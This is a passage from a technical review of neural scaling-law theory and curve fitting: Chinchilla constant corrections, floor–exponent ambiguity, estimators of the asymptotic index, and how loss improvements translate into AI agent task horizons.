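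For data, k* grows as n^(1/(1+b)), as before, even if the learner needs to see each pattern several times. For parameters, Zou and colleagues assume that k* grows as N^γ, where N is now the number of parameters and γ is at most 1. With γ = 1, each additional parameter stores a fixed number of additional patterns. For training steps, they argue that the model learns a rare pattern more slowly both because the pattern comes up less often and because the model corrects less of its error each time. After τ steps, the remaining share of the error on pattern k is about exp(−τ·p_k^r), up to a constant in the exponent. They derive that r is at least 2 in a simplified kind of deep network, and it was 2.03 in their experiment.

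The experiments used 1,000 artificial tokens with frequencies that followed Zipf's law by design. They tested whether the frontier moves as predicted, but not whether real text consists of independent patterns with such frequencies.

The theory also defines the frontier too strictly. Zou and colleagues require the transition zone to become negligibly narrow relative to k* as resources grow. But when frequencies are proportional to k^(−1.5), the patterns that a learner has missed with a probability between 10% and 90% span a roughly eightfold range of ranks, however large n is. The power law still holds because the zone has the same shape at every scale and so changes only the constant factor.

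### Spectra and smooth functions

Another group of theories does not use discrete patterns. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) starts from linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features. The features are usually correlated, but one can recombine them into uncorrelated directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how much the data vary along it and therefore how much error remains if the model ignores it. The list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

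Suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+b)). Without noise, n examples give the learner n equations, enough to determine roughly the first n directions. The remaining error is the sum of the other eigenvalues, which is about n^(−b)/b. This argument is accurate when b is large. For smaller b, Bahri and colleagues reach the same exponent with replica theory, a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

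The index is b for the linear model, whereas it was b/(1+b) for rare patterns. The indices differ because most examples in the rare-pattern model are wasted repeating common patterns, while every example for a linear model carries some information about all directions. The linear model's index exceeds 1 when b does, so the cap at 1 in the rare-pattern model is not a general law of learning.

In a linear model, training steps also behave differently from examples. Novikov notes that gradient descent shrinks the error along each direction exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues then play the same role as the pattern frequencies, and the index is again b/(1+b).

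| What limits learning | Patterns or directions learned | Index | Index if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, for rare patterns | n^(1/(1+b)) | b/(1+b) | 0.33 |
| Parameters, for rare patterns (γ = 1) | N | b | 0.5 |
| Training steps, for rare patterns (r = 2) | τ^(1/(2(1+b))) | b/(2(1+b)) | 0.17 |
| Computation, for rare patterns (balanced growth) | C^(1/(2+b)) | b/(2+b) | 0.2 |
| Examples, for a linear model | n | b | 0.5 |
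| Training steps, for a linear model | τ^(1/(1+b)) | b/(1+b) | 0.33 |

The row for balanced growth comes from putting the exponents for parameters and examples into the Chinchilla formula, with computation proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. This row is closest to the preprint's effective compute, but it depends on a formula that researchers found by fitting data. In Dębowski's view, nobody seems to have derived the scaling law for computation from theory yet.

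Bahri and colleagues trace power-law spectra to geometry. If the inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, n random points leave gaps whose size is proportional to n^(−1/d). A model that interpolates linearly between the points makes errors proportional to the square of the gap, so its squared error falls as n^(−4/d). For d = 20, the index is 0.2, and halving the excess takes 32 times as much data. When Bahri and colleagues set d themselves and trained networks to imitate another network, the exponents closely matched 4/d, but the relationship was less clear for standard image datasets. Their theorem for general networks gives only an upper bound of n^(−1/d), and they expect, but do not prove, that such bounds describe typical behaviour.

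Geometry may not be the whole explanation. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) propose that the structure of the model also contributes to power-law spectra. They argue that if the spectra came only from the data, different network designs trained on the same data should have similar exponents, which they do not.

Hodgkinson and colleagues also warn that other distributions, including power laws with an exponential cut-off, can be impossible to distinguish from power laws in practice. The cut-off would change the far end of a learning curve. If pattern frequencies are proportional to k^(−2)·e^(−k/1,000,000), the index still appears to be about 0.5 at a hundred million examples. But after roughly 10¹² examples, the learner has seen most of the first million patterns, and the curve bends towards an index of 1.

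### What minimax rates guarantee

Statistical learning theory derives power laws without assumptions about frequencies or spectra. A minimax rate is the best guarantee possible for any learner across a whole class of problems. According to Novikov, excess risk falls as n^(−1/2) for a class of rules with limited complexity, and nearly as 1/n if one of the rules is perfect. For functions of d inputs with s derivatives, the rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)), or n^(−0.17) for s = 2 and d = 20.

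These rates come with minimax lower bounds. For every learner and every n, some problem in the class keeps the excess risk above a constant times the rate. The problem can differ for each n, so these bounds don't describe a single learning curve.

The minimax rate for a class of problems can be a power law even though every individual learning curve in the class eventually falls exponentially. For example, suppose there are 1,001 patterns with arbitrary yes-or-no labels, and a learner can only guess the label of a pattern it has not seen. For any n from 1,000 upwards, let 1,000 of the patterns each have a frequency of 1/n and the last one have the remaining frequency. After n examples, the next pattern is new to the learner with a probability of about 368/n, and half of its guesses are wrong, so the risk is about 184/n. The worst-case risk therefore falls no faster than 1/n. But a developer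 faces one distribution, not a new one at each sample size. If the rare patterns each keep a frequency of 1/10,000, the risk is 1.8% after 10,000 examples and 0.0002% after 100,000.

A minimax lower bound limits what can be guaranteed for the whole class, but a particular learner can do much better on its actual data. If a function of 20 inputs depends on only one of them, and the learner can identify it, the exponent for s = 2 could be as high as 0.8. Minimax rates also hold only up to constant factors, so they do not imply regular variation.

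### Power laws from data without power laws

The theories based on patterns and spectra assume a power law in the data, or in features of the data, and derive one for the learning curve. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether the assumed power law is necessary. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked. They then trained small transformers to predict the next node in random walks on the graph, where each step is equally likely to go to any neighbour of the current node. In such a graph, most nodes have a similar number of neighbours, and neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the probabilities of the moves follow a power law.

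The losses still fitted a power law above a floor, with a mean exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for training tokens. The power-law fits had a mean squared error about 7 times smaller than the best exponential fits for parameters, and 24 times smaller for tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that scaling laws are a generic feature of learning to predict sequences with the usual loss, whether or not the data contain power laws.

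Elementary statistics explains part of the result. The model has to estimate a fixed number of probabilities, and with n examples each estimate is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The loss grows with the square of a small error, so the excess loss falls as 1/n. Barkeshli and colleagues prove this for a learner that counts how often each move occurs. This 1/n decline satisfies the preprint's assumption with ρ = 1, even without rare patterns. The finite lists of patterns led to exponential curves because one example was enough to settle an answer, whereas a learner can always improve its estimate of a probability.

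The experiment therefore shows that a power-law learning curve does not require a power law in the data. It is weaker evidence about the far end of the curve. Because the graph is finite, a learner that counted moves would have an exponent of 1 in the long run, but the transformers had an exponent of 0.75. Either the transformers learn less efficiently than counting does, or the experiment stopped before the far end. The experiment compared the power law only with a single exponential with a floor, so many curves that bend slowly remain possible.

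Data without power laws do not always produce a power-law curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) discusses artificial data in which symbols expand into strings of other symbols over several levels. If all the expansion rules are equally common, the learning curve is S-shaped, because the learner picks up all the rules at around the same sample size.

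Simple data produces power laws more readily than it produces small exponents. Hutter argues that a model with finitely many parameters and plenty of data has an exponent of 1/2 or 1, depending on the loss, so exponents below 1/2 require data of unlimited complexity. Later experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues partly agree. They trained transformers first on artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before, and then on text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers. The exponent for parameters fell from 0.98 to 0.55 and then 0.50, but the exponent for data stayed close to 0.5. Data complexity therefore seems to matter, at least for the parameter exponent. Graphs in which a few nodes have very many links gave results similar to those for the random graph, so adding a power law alone had little effect.

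We can't tell from a curve's shape which mechanism produced it. Novikov derives the same power law from rare situations, from the spectrum of a linear model, and from averaging exponential learners whose speeds follow a gamma distribution, and he thinks it is practically impossible to tell these apart from data. Comparing the exponents for different resources is more informative. In the simplest rare-pattern theory, the exponent is b for parameters and b/(1+b) for data, so the data exponent must be smaller. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula to the original measurements and got 0.35 for parameters, which predicts 0.26 for data, but the fitted value was 0.37. Their own two-layer transformers, trained on real text, had exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data. The version by Zou and colleagues can match the refitted pair if γ is set to 0.6. But γ can take any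 value up to 1, so the theory would also have fitted many other pairs of exponents, and the match is weak evidence for it.

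## Fitting the curve to scaling data

Exponents such as 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data come from curve fitting. A researcher trains a few dozen or a few hundred models, picks a formula, and uses a program to find the constants that best fit the measured losses. Anyone measuring the preprint's index ρ would need the same kind of data and could run into the same fitting problems.

### The steps of a fit

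Each training run contributes one point, made up of the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the final loss on held-out text. The Chinchilla researchers trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. All the runs in a fit should use the same type of network, kind of data and training recipe, because the fitted constants depend on these choices, as Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws*. A change of recipe between the small and the large runs could look like a bend in the curve.

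The runs should also include models that are both large and trained on a lot of data. *Skaling* (2026) compares a full grid of model and dataset sizes with an L-shaped selection from it that has few such runs. On the most distant held-out runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about four times as large when it was fitted to the L-shaped selection as when it was fitted to the full grid.

The next choice is the formula. Chinchilla's has five constants to estimate: E, A, B, a and b.

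The researcher then needs a measure of misfit. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* uses the difference r between the logarithms of the predicted and the observed loss, which is roughly the relative error, and applies the Huber loss to it:

½r² if |r| ≤ δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) otherwise, with δ = 0.001.

Errors above 0.1% are common, so most runs fall under the second case, where the penalty grows in proportion to the error. A run off by 10% counts about ten times as much as one off by 1%. With squared errors it would count a hundred times as much, and a few failed runs could dominate the fit.

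No formula gives the best constants directly, so the program starts from a guess and improves it in small steps until no nearby change helps. The result may be only locally best, so the Chinchilla procedure repeats the search from a grid of starting points and keeps the best result. The grid has five values for the floor, five for each exponent and six for each coefficient, for a total of 4,500 combinations.

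Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the fitted constants. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original runs with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all, and fit the formula again. After a few hundred or a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the constants shows how much they depend on which runs were in the sample, but not whether the formula is right.

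A better check on the formula is to predict runs that used more computation than any in the fit. Bryant and Liu, for example, hold back the 10% of runs that used the most. This check is needed because a formula can fit the included runs closely and still predict larger ones poorly. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to all of a large set of the original runs, the formula describes even the largest ones well. But when the fit leaves out the largest runs, the predictions for them get worse the further their computation exceeds that of the fitted runs.

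### The Chinchilla constants and their correction

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit from the Chinchilla paper, published two years earlier. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a scatter plot in the earlier paper, reading each loss off the colour of its point to an accuracy of about 0.01. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and very few tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

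| Constant | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| Coefficient for parameters, A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| Coefficient for data, B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| Exponent for parameters, a | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| Exponent for data, b | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for computation, ab/(a+b) | 0.155 | 0.178 |

(The last row follows from the two rows above it.)

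The optimiser in the original Chinchilla fit stopped too early. The program averaged the Huber losses over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the value hundreds of times smaller, while the optimiser's threshold for negligible improvement stayed fixed. One of the lead Chinchilla researchers confirmed this. Because of the same fault, each bootstrap repetition stopped close to where it had started, so the constants hardly varied. The paper reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs.

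The other fault was that the paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 10¹¹ tokens, this raises the data term by 13%, or about 0.04 nats. The rounding explains most of the poor fit of the published constants, but it barely affects the compute exponent, which is 0.154 with rounding and 0.155 without. Running the optimiser to the end raises the compute exponent to 0.178. Halving the excess risk then takes about 49 times as much computation, compared with 88 times under the unrounded original constants.

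The correction did not change the paper's practical advice. With the refitted constants, the best model size grows as C^0.513, so models and datasets should grow at nearly equal rates. The best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the original constants. The new ratio matches the Chinchilla model and the paper's two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the advice robust.

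The learning curve changed more. For a balanced run, the two sets of constants predict almost the same loss at 10²¹ operations, 2.30 and 2.31, but at 10²⁴ they predict 1.90 and 1.96. Under the original constants, a developer could reach a loss of 1.75 with about 4×10²⁷ operations, but under the refit 1.75 is below the floor, so no amount of computation would reach it.

The refitted values are sensitive to the exclusion of five runs. Including them raises the floor to 1.89, the data exponent to 0.452 and the compute exponent to about 0.196. There is reason to exclude them, because the formula seems to describe runs with so little data poorly. But these five runs out of 245 move the index almost as much as correcting the optimiser did, even though the measure of misfit is meant to limit the influence of outliers.

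### The trade-off between floor and exponent

The floor and the compute exponent rose together in both of these changes. This is a general problem with fitting such curves, because the exponent describes the excess risk, which is the measured loss minus a floor that nobody can observe.

Suppose the loss is 2.0, the floor is 1.7 and the exponent is 0.154. The excess is 0.3, or 15% of the loss, so when the excess falls by 1%, the loss falls by 0.15%. On log-log axes, the raw loss therefore has a slope of 0.154 × 0.15, or about 0.023. Using ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 4.5%.

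The two slopes are easy to confuse. In one of their inequalities, Jafari and colleagues use an "observed compute scaling exponent", which they define as the slope of the raw benchmark loss, without subtracting a floor. For this curve, that exponent would be 0.023. Using the published exponent of 0.154 instead would give more than six times the correct value.

Calculating the exponent from the slope of the loss requires a value for the floor. A higher assumed floor leaves a smaller excess, so the same drop in loss is a larger share of that excess and the estimated exponent is higher. In the example below, the true curve is 1.7 + 0.3·z^(−0.154), where z is effective compute, and the runs range from z = 0.01 to z = 1. The table compares this curve with two others that have the same loss at both ends of the range.

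| Floor | Exponent | Loss at z = 0.1 | Loss at z = 100 | Loss at z = 10,000 | z needed for a loss of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.125 | 2.133 | 1.825 | 1.727 | 44 |
| 1.7 (true) | 0.154 | 2.128 | 1.848 | 1.773 | 90 |
| 1.8 | 0.203 | 2.119 | 1.878 | 1.831 | 920 |

Between z = 0.01 and z = 1, the false curves stay within 0.009 nats of the true one. If each measured loss has an error of about 0.01, we cannot distinguish the three curves from a handful of runs, although their predictions of the compute needed for a loss of 1.85 differ by a factor of about 20. More runs and a wider range of z would both help.

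Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how large such disagreements can be. They call the problem a Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for very different models that fit the same data about equally well. On an artificial dataset, they found two curves whose misfit was within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest training compute, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. With a few dozen runs, chance could easily produce a 1% difference in misfit, so the data give little reason to prefer either curve.

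They also applied the Chinchilla procedure to four published collections of runs and searched for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one it returned. Across these curves, the compute needed to reach a target loss varied by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Some of this variation comes from poor optimisation, because the procedure's own curve had a misfit 2% to 180% above the minimum, so the comparison also admitted curves that were clearly worse than the best one. A denser grid of starting points usually gave a better fit, but on the Llama 3 runs two starting values per constant gave a better fit than five.

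Mlodozeniec and Frei fit the curve with branch and bound, which, unlike an ordinary search, can show how far its answer is from the best one. The method divides the possible values of the constants into boxes. They rewrite the formula so that increasing any constant can only raise the predicted losses. Two opposite corners of a box then give the lowest and highest prediction for each run. If a measured loss lies outside that interval, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the interval. The program adds up the penalties for these unavoidable errors. If the total exceeds the misfit of the best curve found so far, it discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the process. The guarantee on how close the final fit is to the best one holds only for curves of the assumed form with constants in the chosen range.

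### Estimating ρ from marginal returns

Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate ρ without using the floor at all. Their estimator is

ρ̂(z) = −1 − d log[−ℓ′(z)]/d log z.

To estimate ρ, a researcher plots the marginal return against effective compute z on log-log axes, measures the downward slope and subtracts 1. The result is exactly ρ if the marginal return is proportional to z^(−ρ−1). The floor does not affect the estimate because adding a constant to the risk curve does not change the marginal return.

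Noise makes the curve hard to fit. On the earlier curve, with an excess of 0.3 and an exponent of 0.154, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 0.030. If each run's loss has an independent error of 0.01, about the precision of the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the difference between two runs has an error of 0.01·√2, or 0.014, which is nearly half the drop.

Estimating ρ takes at least two such drops, because ρ depends on how quickly the drops shrink. With runs at z, 2z and 4z, the drops are 0.0304 and 0.0273, and ρ is minus the base-2 logarithm of the second divided by the first. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.2, roughly eight times ρ. About one time in 40, the second drop would be negative and the logarithm would be undefined. To reduce the standard error to 0.05 by repetition alone, a developer would have to train each of the three models about 600 times.

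Spacing the runs further apart is much more effective than repeating them. With single runs at z, 100z and 10,000z, the standard error is about 0.05. But the result is an average over four orders of magnitude, which can hide changes within that range. The preprint suggests fitting smooth curves to the data within a moving window. This involves the same compromise, because a wider window gives a steadier estimate but averages over a larger range.

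The estimator is also subject to the trade-off between floor and exponent. For three runs evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, it gives the same answer as fitting a floor, a coefficient and an exponent exactly through the three points. An error that would have shifted the fitted floor now appears as an error in ρ̂.

Jafari and colleagues accept regular variation on a range of the data if the estimated slopes are "statistically flat" there and inequalities like the Potter bounds hold within a tolerance. As printed, this rule covers only the slopes of two other functions in their model, one for efficiency and one for converting loss reductions into capability. But they also mention regular-variation diagnostics for −ℓ′, so they presumably mean to apply it to ρ̂ too.

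The rule is easiest to pass with noisy data. An estimate is statistically flat if the data show no clear evidence that it changes, and with a standard error of 1.2 they rarely will. A more informative rule would also require confidence bands narrow enough to exclude changes that matter.

With very good data, the rule can reject curves that satisfy the assumption. For the earlier example z^(−1.15)·log z, where ρ = 0.15, the estimator gives 0.15 − 1/log z, which is −0.07 at z = 100, 0.04 at z = 10,000 and 0.11 at z = 10¹⁰. A precise enough experiment would find that the slope is not flat.

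The preprint's sensible fallback for such cases is to split the data into intervals and use the highest and lowest slopes in each. These slopes describe only the measured range, not the limit.

### A logarithm that looks like a power law

Even perfect measurements could not determine how the curve behaves in the limit, because beyond the largest run it could take any form consistent with the measured losses. This is true of every extrapolation, but it is a particular concern here because some simple, smooth curves with different indices are almost impossible to tell apart in practice.

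Suppose the excess risk is proportional to (ln z)^(−3), where z counts operations. The marginal return is then proportional to 1/(z·(ln z)⁴), which varies regularly with power −1, so ρ = 0. The local exponent of the excess is 3/ln z, which declines slowly, from 0.057 at z = 10²³ to 0.045 at z = 10²⁹.

A researcher at z = 10²³ who knew the floor and the local exponent might extrapolate with the tangent power law, which has the same excess and slope at that point. After six more orders of magnitude, the true excess is only about 9% above the prediction. If the excess was 0.3 nats at z = 10²³, the gap is 0.0125 nats, hardly more than the assumed error of a single run.

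The curves eventually separate. Cutting the excess by 90% requires about 10¹⁸ times as much compute under the power law and about 10²⁷ times as much under the logarithmic curve. The wrong formula would be good enough for a developer planning the next few models, but the difference between ρ = 0.057 and ρ = 0 could matter a great deal when modeling what happens as effective compute grows without limit.

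In practice, the researcher would not know the floor, which makes the two curves even harder to distinguish. If the logarithmic curve's excess is again 0.3 nats at z = 10²³, a power law with an adjustable floor can match the curve to within about 0.0001 nats from z = 10²⁰ to z = 10²³. No realistic experiment could detect so small a discrepancy. The fitted power law has an exponent of 0.081 and a floor 0.09 nats too high.

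The preprint's estimator has the same problem. On the logarithmic curve, ρ̂ equals 4/ln z, which falls from 0.087 to 0.076 over the same range. A researcher would probably call this flat and correctly conclude that the marginal return varies regularly, but would estimate ρ at about 0.08 when the true value is 0.

### Formulas that allow other shapes

Fitting the Chinchilla formula cannot test the assumption of regular variation, because the formula's compute-optimal curve is always an exact power law above the floor. A test has to compare the formula with others that allow curves that violate the assumption.

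The broken neural scaling law, which dates from 2022, is one such formula. It joins several power laws smoothly, so that the curve on log-log axes looks like a series of straight segments. With one break, and with the floor subtracted, it has the form

e(x) = b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f).

Here x is the resource, b sets the height of the curve, d sets the position of the break, and the size of f determines how gradual the break is. The exponent is c₀ well before the break. Well after it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁ if f is positive and c₀ − c₁ if f is negative. Each further break multiplies the expression by another factor of the same form.

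*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to several inputs at once, such as parameters, examples, training steps and learning rate. It adds terms for bottlenecks, overfitting and badly chosen settings. In the paper's comparison, the unified formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, and its closest competitors were simplified versions of the same formula.

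The saturating formula of Bryant and Liu starts from a different weakness. As a model or its dataset shrinks towards nothing, the Chinchilla formula predicts an infinite loss, although a model that has learned nothing can simply guess. With 32,000 possible tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats. Their formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ.

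L₀ is the loss of the uninformed guess, T is the number of training examples including repetitions, and D is now the number of distinct examples. The last term of h represents overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks as D increases. When h is large, the loss approaches L₀, and when h is small, the excess loss is nearly proportional to h.

Small models can therefore make the exponent look too low. If h falls as z^(−0.154), the local exponent of the excess e(z) is 0.154 × (1 − e(z)/(L₀ − E)). With a floor of 1.7, this exponent rises from 0.131 at a loss of 3.0 to 0.149 at a loss of 2.0. In a fit that ignores the saturation, this gradual rise would appear as noise or shift the estimated floor.

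Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine collections of runs, including five published ones for language models. For each collection, they held out the runs with the most computation in one test and the runs with the most data in another. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, by a median factor of 1.5 over the best competitor.

| Newer formula | Held-out runs | Error of the Chinchilla formula | Error of the newer formula |
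|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | Chinchilla collection, most computation | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Saturating | Farseer collection, most computation | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Saturating | Small models repeatedly trained on simple stories, most computation | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Unified | Chinchilla collection | 1.7% | 0.4% |

(The errors are root-mean-square differences in log loss, which are close to percentages when small. The two tests on the Chinchilla collection need not have held back the same runs.)

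The newer formulas clearly describe language model losses better than Chinchilla's, at least somewhat beyond the fitted range, but each formula's designers ran the comparison themselves. The improvement is also less impressive when the remaining error is compared with the gain from added compute. An error of 0.8% at a loss of 2.0 is 0.016 nats, about half the reduction in loss from doubling the compute in the earlier example.

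Caballero and colleagues find that their extended broken power law predicts the Chinchilla runs much better than the Chinchilla formula does. Bryant and Liu find that the older version with two breaks has an error of 6.7% on those runs, almost three times that of the Chinchilla formula. The results probably differ because Bryant and Liu followed the usual practice of combining model size, data and computation into a single number before fitting the older version. Like the preprint's effective compute, that number does not reflect how well balanced a run is, and adding breaks to the curve does not fix this.

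Neither improvement provides much information about the index. In the saturating formula, the far end of the curve is again a sum of powers. If N grows as C^s and each example is used once, the three terms in h fall with exponents α·s, β·(1 − s) and δ·(1 − s) − γ·s, and the smallest of these is the index. As an illustration, Bryant and Liu set γ to 0.5 and δ to 1. Under balanced growth, the overfitting term then falls faster than the other two, so the index is the same as Chinchilla's. But if the supply of distinct data runs out and the developer keeps enlarging the model, the overfitting term grows and the loss eventually rises, which violates the assumption that the curve never rises.

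The unified formula is too flexible to test the assumption. Caballero and colleagues show that, with enough breaks, it can approximate any continuous positive function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. It could therefore fit a logarithmic curve or one with repeated waves, so a good fit would not show which was correct.

### Breaks beyond the data

In a broken power law with finitely many breaks, the index is the exponent after the last break. It does not depend on the earlier segments, including any that a developer has measured.

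A break can be invisible from a short distance. Suppose the excess risk is

e(z) = 0.3·z^(−0.154)·(1 + (z/10,000)²)^0.052.

This is a broken power law whose exponent falls from 0.154 to 0.05 around z = 10,000. At z = 100 the last factor changes the excess by only 0.0005%, so a developer whose largest run is at z = 100 would see what looks like a pure power law. Every method described so far would give an index of about 0.154 at best, and a bootstrap would not reveal the error, because none of the resampled runs is near the break. Halving the excess takes about 90 times as much compute well before the break and about a million times as much well beyond it.

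Caballero and colleagues examined how close to a break the data must come to predict what follows it. They trained small networks on a task called sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether the number of bits switched on among 4 particular bits, hidden among 40, is even or odd. The networks made no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improved rapidly. When each point was averaged over more than 100 repetitions, the unified formula could predict the later improvement from the early results.

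This shows that a break can sometimes be predicted. Averaging revealed very small departures from the flat part of the curve, and the form of the curve suited the task. But Caballero and colleagues also ran a simulation without noise, equivalent to averaging infinitely many repetitions, and the formula could predict what came after a break only when the fitted points were close enough to the break. Repeating small runs to remove noise therefore cannot replace runs near the break.

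The exponent can also rise at a break. If it rose from 0.154 to 0.3 at z = 10,000, the same developer would overestimate the compute needed for each later halving, predicting a 90-fold increase when about 10-fold would be enough. The data up to z = 100 would be practically identical in both cases.

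## From expected risk to capability, failure rates and catastrophe

A learning curve gives only the average loss at each level of effective compute, even when its floor and every later break are known exactly. People who use scaling laws in forecasts usually want to predict other quantities, such as how long a task an AI system can finish, how often it fails badly, or how likely a catastrophe is. Predicting any of these requires a second function, from loss to outcome, and an error in that function makes the forecast as inaccurate as an error in the curve does.

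When both functions are power laws, their exponents multiply. If excess risk falls as z^(−ρ) and the outcome grows as excess risk to the power −q, then the outcome grows as z^(qρ). Fitting losses can at best provide ρ, so q has to come from other data or from a model of the task.

### Task length when every step can fail

The simplest model treats a task as a chain of n steps that must all succeed. Suppose each step fails independently with probability e(z), which has no floor. The chance of finishing is (1 − e)^n, which equals one half when n = ln 2/(−ln(1 − e)), or about ln 2/e when e is small. A system that fails on 1% of steps completes 69-step tasks half the time, and one that fails on 0.1% completes 693-step tasks half the time. If e(z) falls as z^(−ρ), this task length grows as z^ρ, so q = 1.

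Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula for any success rate and argue that scores on short tasks understate progress. Raising the accuracy of each step by half a percentage point, from 99% to 99.5%, doubles the length of task the system can complete. A forum post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, makes a similar argument informally.

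The argument is right about accuracy, but it doesn't make computation any more productive. With ρ = 0.15, each halving of the failure rate or doubling of task length still takes about 100 times as much effective compute. Task length can grow exponentially over time only if effective compute does too. If a developer's effective compute grew tenfold every year, task length would grow by 41% a year.

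The forum post starts from a different curve, on which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Taken literally, this makes the task length infinite at a finite amount of compute. If accuracy is 90% and rises by 2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 100% after five increases. The curve must therefore flatten before then, and the task length near that point depends almost entirely on how it flattens.

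A floor has the opposite effect. If 0.1% of steps are impossible to get right, no amount of compute can raise the half-success length above 693 steps. But the floor of a language model's loss is not such a failure rate, because a model can finish a task without guessing which of several reasonable wordings a particular writer chose.

### Errors that depend on earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant, using a task that requires neither knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each word. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The models had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

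To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as they added errors. Earlier errors also reduced the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that reasoned before answering. Steps are therefore not independent, at least for models that answer immediately.

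Real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so the evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, counted in human time. This is the step-failure model with very short steps. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, which is 3.1 times shorter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

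The failure rate may appear to decline with task length because an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose some tasks have a high constant failure rate per minute and others a low one. Among longer tasks, a larger share of the successes come from the easier kind, so the average failure rate appears to decline with length even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that, because of such differences in difficulty, the same horizon curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during a task in a broad family of models, so the curve can't show which is happening.

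Running the same task twice provides the missing information. If an agent either always or never solves a given task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one does. If tasks of a given length are all equally hard, it equals the square of that chance. In Zhao's model, a task of length t has a cumulative failure rate proportional to t^k times a random difficulty, and the failure rate rises during the task if k is above 1. The chance of two successes at length t therefore equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) t.

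For the five frontier models in METR's first data release, Zhao's estimates from runs in different batches all point to k above 1. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that a long task behaves like a longer stretch of the same process as a short one.

The value of k affects projections because it changes the exponent. If training multiplies the failure rate at every stage of a task by e(z), the horizon grows as z^(ρ/k) instead of z^ρ. Zhao cites another analysis of the METR data whose results correspond to 1/k of about 0.6. With that value and an index ρ of 0.15, horizons would grow only as about z^0.09.

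### Compute and time horizons

Actual horizons have grown much faster with compute than that. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared the horizons of OpenAI's models with the company's total research compute from 2018 to 2025. They estimated the compute by converting spending data, including tax filings, from dollars into operations. Horizons and compute both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate.

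Their model explains how this could happen. The horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A, so Y = F(A·C). Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute X:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·X^λ, with β and λ positive.

The first factor allows ideas to get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to X^λ/A^β. It can only stay constant if the two powers grow equally fast, which means that log A grows λ/β times as fast as log X. If training and experiments take fixed shares of total compute, it follows that

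growth of Y = κ·(1 + λ/β)·growth of compute,

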